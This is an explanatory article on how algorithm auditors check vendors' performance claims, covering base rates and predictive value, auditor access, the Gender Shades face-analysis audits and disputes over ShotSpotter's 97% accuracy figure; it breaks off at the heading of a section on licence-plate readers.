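# How Algorithm Auditors Test and Challenge Vendors' Performance Claims about AI Systems

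## Performance claims and the people who check them

Algorithm auditors independently evaluate software that makes or informs decisions, partly to find out whether it works as well as its seller says. A performance claim is a statement by a vendor, the company that develops or sells an AI system, about how well the system works. For example, a vendor might claim that a face recognition product is 99% accurate or that a hiring tool is free of bias. Customers often take such claims on trust because checking them requires test data, staff time and some statistical skill.

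In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated from a national survey that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025. Among those with predictive AI, which estimates such things as a patient's risk of deteriorating, 74% had models from the company that supplies their electronic health records. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that 70.7% of the hospitals using machine learning in 2024 reported evaluating all or most of their models for accuracy, and 56.9% for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and some could have counted a very light check as an evaluation. Staff who use a system every day cannot make up for a missing test. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and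 so cannot judge how the software performs across a population.

The simplest performance claim is an accuracy figure, which anyone with the product and suitable test cases can try to reproduce. A comparison with rivals is harder to check, because the auditor also needs the rivals' products and must run them all on the same data. A claim of no bias is harder still, because it covers every group of people and every kind of error. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against IntelliVision, a Californian seller of face recognition software for home security. According to the FTC, the company had made both of these harder claims, advertising one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias".

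Developers of the most capable AI models also claim that their models pose little risk. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates such models, reviewed that argument. Reviewers can't check this kind of claim against a test set of catastrophes, so they have to assess the developer's reasoning and any measurements that support it.

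### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose a vendor sells banks a tool that flags fraudulent transfers, and advertises 92.5% accuracy. The vendor tested the tool on 1,000 past transfers, half of them fraudulent and half honest. Investigators had already established which were which. Auditors call this correct answer, against which they score a system's output, the ground truth. In some fields it is cheap to obtain, and in others people dispute it or never learn it. The test came out like this:

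| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raises an alert | 450 true positives | 25 false positives | 475 |
| Tool stays silent | 50 false negatives | 475 true negatives | 525 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The tool catches 450 frauds and clears 475 honest transfers out of 1,000 transfers, so its accuracy is 92.5%. The false negative rate is the share of frauds that the tool misses, 50 out of 500, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of honest transfers that it wrongly flags, 25 out of 500, or 5%. Medical writers usually report the complements of these rates, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A bank employee looking at an alert needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct, 450 out of 475, or about 95%.

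Now a bank installs the tool. Only one in 100 of its transfers is fraudulent, a frequency called the base rate. Out of 10,000 transfers, 100 are frauds, and the tool catches 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest transfers, which makes 495 false alerts. Accuracy has gone up slightly, to 94.95%, but a tool that never raised an alert would be right 99% of the time. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 15%, so most of the calls the bank's staff make about alerts will be to honest customers.

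Nothing about the tool has changed between the two settings. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the false negative rate and *f* for the false positive rate, the arithmetic is

positive predictive value = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

and the second term in the brackets, the false alerts, takes over as *b* shrinks. For this tool most alerts are wrong as soon as fewer than one transfer in 19 is fraudulent.

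In medicine, a positive result from a given test is less likely to be correct where the condition is rarer. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide for makers of diagnostic tests, gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its positive predictive value is 82% where half the people tested have the condition, and 19% where one in 20 has it. In *One or two serological assay testing strategy*, a modelling study of blood tests for hepatitis B and C, even a test with 99% specificity produced as many false positives as true ones when 1% of people had the infection. Below 0.1%, false positives outnumbered true ones by more than ten to one. The guide also warns against comparing products by their predictive values unless the populations tested are alike, and this applies directly to vendors' comparisons with rivals. Sensitivity and specificity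 vary less from one place to another, though they can also change when the people or the conditions differ.

Most such systems produce a score, and someone sets the threshold above which the system raises an alert or declares a match. Say the fraud tool scores transfers from 0 to 100 and the figures above are for a threshold of 70. At 50 it might catch 96 of the bank's 100 frauds while flagging 1,485 honest transfers; at 90 it might catch 60 and flag 99. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alerts, and the right balance depends on how much harm each does. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes a real medical test whose cutoff gave a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%, so it missed only 2% of people who had the disease but wrongly flagged 84% of those who did not. An error rate therefore means little without the threshold that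 produced it, and the vendor's stated rates no longer apply if a customer changes the threshold.

Vendors and researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve") to describe a system without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the system gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two frauds score 80 and 40 and three honest transfers score 60, 30 and 10, the fraud scores higher in five of the six pairs of a fraud and an honest transfer, and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The base rate does not affect the AUC, because each comparison uses one positive and one negative. This makes the AUC convenient for comparing systems, but a buyer cannot tell from it how many alerts will be false or how the system behaves at the threshold in use.

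Averages can also hide poor performance on a subgroup, meaning a part of the tested population, such as women over 40, for which an auditor measures performance separately. If a system is right for 98% of 900 people and 70% of another 100, it gives 952 correct answers out of 1,000, and the vendor can truthfully advertise 95.2% accuracy. Yet people in the smaller group encounter errors 15 times as often as everyone else. If they had made up 1% of the test instead of 10%, the overall figure would have been 97.7%, with the system no more accurate for them. Small subgroups are also hard to measure. With 100 people, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so an auditor who wants a more precise figure must recruit more people from the subgroup than a random sample would contain. Auditors must also choose what to compare across groups, because different measures of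 equal treatment can conflict.

### Who does the checking

AI researchers took the word "audit" partly from the social sciences. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts how social scientists have for decades used experiments called audit studies to measure discrimination in housing and employment. In a typical study, researchers send out matched applicants who differ only in race and count the replies. Other auditors look to regulated industries. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) give the example of American carmakers, which must disclose fuel economy and verify the figure themselves, after which the Environmental Protection Agency can audit it. In *Algorithm Audits*, the computer scientist Christo Wilson says an audit should ask whether the system does what its maker says it does and whether it contains hidden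 problems that could lead to unfairness.

The vendor's internal teams are closest to the product. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count their checks as an audit if the team, or at least the process, is separate from the engineering of the system. An internal team can see almost everything, but outsiders have good reason to discount its favourable results.

In a contracted audit, the vendor or its customer pays or engages an outside firm or team. The findings can still be unfavorable. In *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) cites a civil rights audit that Meta commissioned of its own platform, which found failures on matters from voter suppression to hate speech. But the contract can give the vendor power over what the public reads. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review of part of its August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes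 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusion.

Third-party auditors, such as academics, journalists and campaign groups, have no contract with the vendor. They choose their own targets and often work without the vendor's permission or knowledge. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies published in computing venues from 2018 to 2022. They also describe two drawbacks of independence: auditors struggle to get the information they need, and vendors may retaliate or attack their methods.

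Some auditors work for the state. Government auditors check how public bodies spend money and run programmes, so they examine AI when a public body buys it. Regulators enforce the law against companies. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, its Information Commissioner's Office and the Australian competition regulator all have the power to audit algorithms, as does the Netherlands Court of Audit, a government auditor. According to Groves, the Australian and Dutch bodies have used this power sparingly.

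Writers on algorithm auditing use the same terms differently. Cen and Alur use "external" for an outside firm hired by the company it audits, while Birhane and colleagues call such a firm "internal" because it has a contract with the company. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) reports an older convention under which studies by academics and journalists are not audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose "third-party" audits of the leading AI developers, meaning reviews with deep access to confidential material. Developers today grant such access mostly through private contracts. Because the terms vary, it is worth establishing who paid for any audit and who could have stopped its publication.

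### What an auditor gets to see

Brundage and colleagues observe that a company's statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while independent assessors are credible but often lack access. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal workings, such as its parameters (the numbers set by training) and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) places various "grey-box" arrangements between the two, in which the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer.

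Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to documents and data, which is separate from access to the system itself. It can include the training data, source code, design decisions, deployment details and the vendor's own test results. An auditor could have every parameter of the fraud tool and still not know that half the transfers in the vendor's test were fraudulent. Some auditors have less than black-box access. They cannot choose the inputs, so they work from records of what the system did in use.

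Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access. With it, auditors can be sure they are observing the system's own behaviour, and the vendor gives up no trade secrets, though Cen and Alur accept that such tests cannot show whether the developers followed good practice. Casper and colleagues stress how much these tests miss. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and a vendor that knows the test can adjust the system's answers on just those cases. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the access an auditor needs depends on the claim. A few thousand well-chosen queries can settle whether an accuracy figure is right, but not whether the risk of catastrophe is very low.

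### False claims and unsupported claims

A vendor's claim is false if the evidence contradicts it, and unsupported if the vendor lacks adequate evidence for it, whether or not it is true. American advertising law has long drawn this distinction. In the FTC's *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation* (2002), a claim is false where scientific evidence demonstrates its falsity, and unsubstantiated where the advertiser lacks a "reasonable basis" for asserting it. Studies that an advertiser produces later do not count as support it had when it made the claim.

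If a bank repeats the fraud vendor's test on 1,000 fresh transfers of the same mix and the tool gets 80% right, the claim of 92.5% accuracy is false. If the vendor had instead tested the tool on only 40 transfers and got 37 right, the result would also be 92.5%, but a tool with a true accuracy of 85% would do at least as well about one time in eight. The claim would then be unsupported, though it may be correct. An auditor needs the product and the ground truth to show that a claim is false, but needs the vendor's evidence to show that it is unsupported. FTC staff request that evidence in an investigation, while academics seldom see it.

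The FTC used both theories against IntelliVision. It alleged that the company's comparison with rivals was false or misleading, and that the company had no support for its claim of zero bias. The case ended in a settlement, so these remained allegations.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report gives a clear example of a claim that was unsupported but probably true. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this, partly because a survey of how people used the model was small and coarse. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including the results of its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

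## Face analysis products tested from outside by academic researchers

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii each sold software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph of the face. Their documentation made hardly any testable claims. None reported a score on an existing test of gender classification, Microsoft warned that its service "may not always be 100% precise", and Megvii's terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured the products' accuracy and was the first study to break down the accuracy of such software by skin type and gender together. Subgroup testing of commercial AI largely began with it. Vendors gave their own figures later, in their replies to the study.

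Facial analysis software describes a face, for example by estimating the person's gender or age, or whether they are smiling. Facial recognition software tries to identify a person by comparing their face with photographs of known people. Amazon and the researchers later argued over whether a test of one kind of software is evidence about the other.

Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, had a personal reason to study face analysis software. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), prepared for a committee of the US Congress, she recalls that such software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

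### Why the older test sets hid the problem

Researchers usually assembled large collections of faces by running face detection software over photographs from the web and keeping whatever it found. The tests therefore left out the kinds of faces that the software tended to miss. One standard collection of celebrity faces was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One face recognition system had a reported accuracy of 97.35% on it, with no breakdown by race or gender.

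Buolamwini and Gebru examined two newer sets of face photographs by labelling one photograph of each person for skin type. The US government's standards institute released the first, IJB-A, in 2015 and meant it to be geographically diverse. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of the second set, Adience. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, too few to affect a product's overall accuracy much or to measure its accuracy for that group precisely.

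### Photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru built a new image set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of members of six national parliaments. They chose parliaments that ranked high for their share of women, three from countries where most people have darker skin (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three from countries where most have lighter skin (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). Parliamentarians are public figures, and government websites post their portraits under permissive licences. The set included 1,270 people, of whom 21.3% were darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

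Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race because people who share a racial label can differ widely in skin colour, and because racial categories change from country to country. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer and which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. The scale is coarse for this purpose, since three of its six types cover people whom others would see as white. Buolamwini, Gebru and a third person labelled every portrait, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final labels. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", so that an error of one type would seldom put a portrait in the wrong group.

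The labellers assigned each person one of two genders based on the person's name, title (such as Mr or Ms) and appearance, so the ground truth was how others perceived the person's gender. The vendors' products used the same two categories, and no vendor explained whether its software was supposed to detect sex or gender identity.

### The test of 2017

All three vendors sold gender classification through an API, an interface to which a customer's program sends an image and from which it gets back an answer. Buolamwini and Gebru submitted the portraits in April and May 2017 as any developer could have done. This was black-box access, and it required no vendor's cooperation. The share of each group to whom the products assigned the wrong gender was as follows:

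| | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(*Gender Shades* labels these figures as one minus the positive predictive value, but the arithmetic fits the plain share of each group that the product got wrong, which is also how the follow-up study defines its error rate.)

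Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Buolamwini told Congress that error rates reached 47% for women with the darkest skin, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. IBM's product would have had an overall error rate of about 5% instead of 12.1% if the test set had had the same mix of people as IJB-A and the error rates in the table had stayed the same.

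Picture quality is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, with less variation in pose, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were of good quality and who had the widest spread of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The other two products misclassified 33.1% and 36.0% of the darker-skinned women. The comparison is rough because this subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors. Darker skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting oneself as a man or a woman, that were rare in the photographs used to train the software.

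The paper lists Gebru's employer as Microsoft Research, so one of its two authors worked for a vendor whose product was tested. Microsoft's product performed best, and it did so again the following year in a retest that did not involve Gebru.

### Notice, naming and a second test

On December 19, 2017, the auditors sent their paper to the three vendors with the company names removed. The results became public, with names, in February 2018, first in the *New York Times* and then at an academic conference. Computer security researchers similarly tell the maker about a flaw in private, allow time for repairs and then publish. Naming several competitors at once adds pressure because each company knows that customers can compare them.

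All three vendors released new versions, IBM 66 days after the notice and the other two after about 190 days. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested products from two vendors that the first study had not named: Amazon, which was marketing its Rekognition service to police forces, and Kairos, a small company whose chief executive had publicly discussed the first study. No vendor had received the portraits between the two studies.

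| | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Their results resemble those of the named vendors a year earlier, but this is limited evidence that publicity prompted the named vendors to improve, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and so nobody knows how fast they were improving. A commentary in Communications of the ACM also points out that the study does not prove the first audit caused the repairs. There is other evidence that it did at IBM and Microsoft. Both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their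 new versions, and the improvement was largest for the group that the audit had singled out. Megvii said much less, at least in English.

The vendors could also have tuned the new versions to this one test. They lacked the portraits, but the paper described them well enough for anyone to build a similar set. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) later tested products on different photographs, using 1,600 pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups, in October 2019. Microsoft's product got the gender right in 99.94% of them and Amazon's in 99.75%, with almost no difference between groups. Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited, scored 86%, and its accuracy was 19 points lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. So the repairs also worked on new faces, although 20 celebrities is a small sample of any group.

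The fixes did not extend to other tasks. When the auditors tested the same products on age estimation, counting any answer within eight years as correct, Microsoft's and Amazon's products were each about 29 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for the group with the highest accuracy. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks on which they have been publicly tested.

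### Amazon's reply

Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services, responded to the follow-up paper in January 2019 in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He called the paper misleading and said Amazon could not reproduce its results.

His main objection was that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Police use Rekognition to match faces, while the study tested a separate feature for describing them, built with different technology and training data. According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs testing for bias, and that police can use gender classification to narrow a search. A group of researchers including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio supported her. Insurance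 Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) quotes their view that bias in one system "is cause for concern in the other".

Amazon was right that an error rate for guessing gender cannot be converted into an error rate for identifying people, and it had grounds to object because the paper described the products it tested as facial recognition. The gender results were still a reason to test recognition directly, and when a government laboratory later tested many vendors' software, it found large differences between demographic groups. Amazon's objection also does not affect the paper's main finding, because the study measured the accuracy of gender classification, which Amazon sold too.

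Wood also objected to the confidence setting. Rekognition gives each answer a confidence score, and Amazon advised police to disregard face matches below 99%. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, made a similar complaint and quoted Amazon's documentation, which recommended the same threshold for attributes such as gender wherever a mistake could harm the person in the picture. The auditors had used whichever gender the product rated more likely, whatever the score. Buolamwini answered that a system can be confident and wrong, and that users often keep the default settings. At least one customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, did not follow Amazon's advice. It used Rekognition to search about 350,000 mug shots and said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It added that it treated the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

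This objection is stronger than the first, because the confidence threshold can change the result a great deal. IBM ran its own version of the audit on its new software and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence above 99%. Such a threshold lowers the error rate partly by leaving hard cases unanswered, and these may be concentrated in one group. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A fair test at 99% would therefore have to report how many people in each group got no answer. Neither IBM's figure nor Amazon's reply included this. The follow-up's 31.4% is the error rate a customer would have got from Rekognition without a threshold, and it may overstate the errors of a customer who followed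 the advice.

Wood's third complaint was that the study tested an old version, since Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. Buolamwini asked how many customers had switched to the new one. The results were out of date when published, as the near-perfect gender scores of October 2019 tend to confirm, but they fairly represented what Amazon was selling in August 2018.

Amazon offered two of its own tests in place of the auditors'. In one, it ran the new version on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. It published neither the images nor the error rates, and Buolamwini objected that outsiders could not assess the result without knowing who was in the sample. Amazon did not give enough evidence to support its claim, though the 2019 test suggests the claim was roughly true. In the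 other test, Amazon compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and reported no false matches at the 99% threshold, but it did not say how many true matches the product missed at that setting.

### What the portraits could not test

Neither study measured how well any product identified individuals. Official portraits are easy to analyze because the lighting is even and the sitter cooperates, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday pictures. The follow-up left out faces that a product failed to detect, so its results could hide the kind of failure Buolamwini had experienced with her own face. One reason for choosing Megvii was earlier research in which face recognition systems developed in Asia did better on Asian faces and Western systems did better on Western ones. The set included no Asian parliament, so the portraits could test only half of that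 idea.

Accuracy was only part of the researchers' concern about police use. Buolamwini wrote to Amazon in June 2018 that the potential for abuse would remain even if its products were flawless, FedScoop reports.

In June 2020, during the protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM withdrew from the face recognition market and shut down its API. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face recognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its face recognition until Congress passed a law regulating the technology.

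## Gunshot detection, where the true answer is often unknown

Buolamwini and Gebru established the correct answer for every portrait before they tested a product, but the true answer is often unknown with ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire. Officers who respond to an alert often cannot determine what made the sound, so nobody can tell whether the alert was correct. ShotSpotter's Californian vendor, now called SoundThinking, had more than 170 police departments as customers by 2024 and has long advertised 97% accuracy.

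### From a bang to an alert

The company mounts sensors on rooftops and utility poles, typically two to 12 per square kilometre. Each sensor detects sudden loud sounds and records when they arrive. The system calculates where a sound came from using the differences in arrival time between three or more sensors. Software then turns the sound and data about the incident into an image, and a classifier assesses whether the image looks like gunfire.

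ShotSpotter staff labelled the examples used to train its classifier. Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, all ShotSpotter employees, acknowledge in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021) that there is usually no ground truth, such as shell casings or video, and that some labels are probably wrong. After the classifier has assessed a sound, an employee at a review centre listens to the recording, looks at the waveform, and either alerts the police or dismisses the sound. The company aims to complete the whole process within 60 seconds.

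### How the company arrives at 97%

The figure depends on customers' complaints, and an alert that nobody complains about counts as correct. When a police department reports a possible error, the company investigates and decides what happened. It may find a false alert, a real shot that it wrongly dismissed, a shot that the sensors missed, a location that was off by more than 25 metres, or no error.

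The company paid a consulting firm, Edgeworth, to review the calculation, which makes this a contracted audit. For *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (Edgeworth Analytics, 2022) and *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (Edgeworth Economics, 2023), the consultants asked for the number of alerts, customers' error reports with the company's verdict on each, and some sample monthly scorecards. They calculated an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022, when the company sent 270,367 alerts. Customers reported that 0.36% of alerts were not gunfire, below the 0.5% "false positive rate" the company advertised. That rate is a share of all alerts, rather than of bangs that weren't gunfire, so the company was in effect claiming a positive predictive value of 99.5%.

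Edgeworth recognised that customers who seldom complain make the system look more accurate than it is. When it removed the customers who complained least, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so a few quiet customers were not inflating the average by much. The test cannot detect under-reporting by nearly all customers, because it only compares them with one another. Chicago was one of the vendor's two largest customers, and its police never complained when an alert led to nothing, according to End Police Surveillance's *Research Findings*, a web page critical of the vendor.

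### Dispatch records in Chicago and New York

Outsiders instead looked at what police found when they responded. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, analysed Chicago's dispatch records from July 2019 to April 2021. Its *ShotSpotter is a Failure* reports that 89% of police deployments prompted by ShotSpotter turned up no gun-related crime and 86% turned up no crime at all. The group's lawyers used the analysis in court to support a defendant challenging the reliability of the alerts, so the group was not neutral.

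Chicago's inspector general, a government auditor, got a similar result in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), which covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those outcomes were probably gun-related crimes. That is 10.9% of the alerts with a recorded outcome, or 9.1% of all alerts. The office included alerts that dispatchers had tagged as duplicates, which may have lowered the rate, since one shooting can set off several alerts but produce one crime report. It concluded that responses to alerts rarely produced documented evidence of a gun crime, but not that the other alerts were false.

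New York police sort alerts into three groups, which makes it easier to see how often the cause is unknown. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, gives the results for 940 alerts in June 2023. Police confirmed a shooting after 122 of them (13%) and decided that 47 (5%) were unfounded, for example because someone had set off firecrackers. They could not establish what had happened in the other 771 (82%). Across eight sampled months, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%.

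The 47 unfounded alerts were 5% of the month's alerts, about 14 times the 0.36% rate that Edgeworth calculated from complaints across all customers. One month in one city is a small sample, but it suggests that complaints cover only a fraction of the false alerts that police recognise.

The Comptroller's auditors also criticised the performance target in the city's contract. The company had to score at least 90% on this formula:

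score = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + wrongly dismissed shootings)

A false alert raises the score because the formula counts every alert as a success. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 78%. Another 165 false alerts would have raised it to 90%. Even on this generous measure, the company missed the target in Manhattan in eight months of 2022, though it met the target in all five boroughs in the first half of 2023.

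### The company's replies

SoundThinking's *Why the MacArthur Justice Center Report is Wrong* objects that a false positive is an alert when there was no gunfire, not an alert after which police found no evidence. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* takes the same view. Replying to the Comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) pointed out that revolvers do not eject shell casings, that people who fire from cars may carry the casings away, and that witnesses often refuse to talk. It also supplied recordings of what it said was obvious gunfire, from alerts that police had never confirmed. If the recordings are of gunfire, some unconfirmed alerts are real, but the company picked the recordings, so they cannot be used to estimate how many.

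The company is right that 89% is not an error rate, but two of its other arguments are circular. It calls an alert "digital evidence that gunfire occurred", which assumes the alert is correct. It also argues that the absence of an emergency call means little because people seldom report gunfire. Edgeworth's reports cite an estimate that 88% of gunfire goes unreported, but that estimate is based on ShotSpotter data from Washington, DC, so a firecracker that set off an alert there would have looked like an unreported shooting.

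### One set of records, several accuracy figures

Suppose a city receives 1,000 alerts. Police find evidence of a shooting after 100 of them, find a harmless cause for 50, and find nothing after the other 850. They complain to the vendor about five. The positive predictive value then depends on what one assumes about the alerts that left no trace:

| Assumption | Alerts counted as real | Positive predictive value |
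|---|---|---|
| All 850 were false | 100 | 10% |
| Half of the 850 were real | 525 | 52.5% |
| The 850 were real as often as the 150 that police resolved | 667 | 67% |
| All 850 were real | 950 | 95% |
| Every alert was real unless police complained | 995 | 99.5% |

The uncertainty comes down to one unknown. Let *c* be the share of alerts that police confirm and *r* the chance that they find evidence after a real shot. If false alerts never turn up evidence by coincidence, then

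positive predictive value = *c* / *r*

New York police confirmed 13% of alerts in June 2023. If 90% of the alerts were real, officers found evidence for about one in seven real alerts, and if only half were real, they found it for about one in four. Either rate is possible, and the dispatch records cannot show which is closer. The 97% claim is therefore unsupported, though nobody has shown it to be false. The claimed false positive rate of 0.5% looks weaker, at least for New York in that month.

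Follow-up searches by police in St. Louis provide some evidence about *r*. Mares, Murphy and Maier (2026), two of whom work for the city's police, studied alerts from January 2021 to September 2025 in *FY21 - SPI ShotSpotter Expansion Evaluation*. They grouped the alerts and emergency calls into incidents, 50,371 of which involved ShotSpotter. The first response produced a crime report in 6.1% of these. Police also made 16,729 follow-up searches where the first response had found nothing, and 22.2% of those searches turned up evidence. So the first officers on the scene miss a good deal of evidence, as the company says.

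Mares and colleagues add the two percentages and conclude that police eventually confirmed 28% of incidents, but the percentages have different denominators. First responses produced 3,062 crime reports and follow-ups produced 3,713, which together come to only about 13% of the 50,371 incidents. Police could have confirmed close to 28% only if the searches they never made would have succeeded as often as those they did make, but the success rate fell as police made more searches.

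The comparison with calls from the public is more favorable to the company. When ShotSpotter was the only source, 4.2% of incidents led to a crime report. When the only source was a member of the public or an officer reporting shots fired, 6.3% did. Police seldom find evidence in either case, though callers can also mistake fireworks for gunfire.

### Shots that produce no alert

Missed shots are harder to count, because without an alert there may be no response to examine. Police learn of a missed shot only if somebody calls, gets hurt or finds evidence. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 alerts in the example were real and police hear of 50 shots that the system missed. The system appears to have detected 500 of 550 shots, or 91%. But if those 50 are only a fifth of the shots it missed, it missed 250 and detected 67%. New York's contract formula would give 95% in both cases.

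A live-fire test avoids this problem because the testers know when they fired. In December 2018, police in Pittsburgh fired three handguns from nine positions, for a total of 324 shots in 162 tests. Calhoun and colleagues report that ShotSpotter detected the gunfire in all 162 tests and located it to within 25 metres in 96.9% of them. Conditions were favourable, with little wind and an unusually dense network of sensors. The police fired only guns, so the test could not measure false alerts, and a system that labelled every bang as gunfire would also have had a perfect detection rate.

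The St. Louis evaluation found a lower detection rate in ordinary use. Mares and colleagues started from homicides, because victims usually die or are found at the scene, which gives police a fairly reliable time and place. In the areas with continuous coverage, 94 of 144 outdoor homicides (65%) matched an alert. Nineteen of the 144 matched sounds that ShotSpotter had picked up and dismissed. The real miss rate is probably lower than the remaining 35%, because police records contain wrong times and places and some of the killings may not have involved a gun, but it would have to be much lower to agree with the Pittsburgh result.

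### Data that would settle the question

Critics have asked for the kind of testing that is routine for other forensic methods. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that SoundThinking has largely skipped validation testing and error-rate analysis. In an expert report, Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) conclude that the methods behind the 97% figure lack reasonable scientific rigour.

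Independent testers could fire guns, set off fireworks and make other loud noises in several neighbourhoods without warning the company's reviewers. This would measure how often the system misses gunfire and how often it mistakes a harmless bang for a shot. It would not give the positive predictive value, which also depends on the ratio of harmless bangs to real shots in a neighbourhood. To estimate that value, investigators would need to take a random sample of everyday alerts and examine each one thoroughly, with daylight searches and camera footage. They could estimate *r* by sending officers to places where video showed that someone had fired a gun, without telling the officers what the video showed.

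Giving a random sample of dismissed sounds the same treatment would show how often the company rejects real gunfire. St. Louis had 168,554 dismissed sounds in under five years. Only separate recording equipment would reveal shots that ShotSpotter's sensors never picked up. Some cities lack even basic records. In Fayetteville, North Carolina, Duke University researchers could not compare the accuracy of alerts with that of emergency calls because they had no data on whether police had verified reported gunshots at the scene, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation*.

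### Misread licence plates in Roseville

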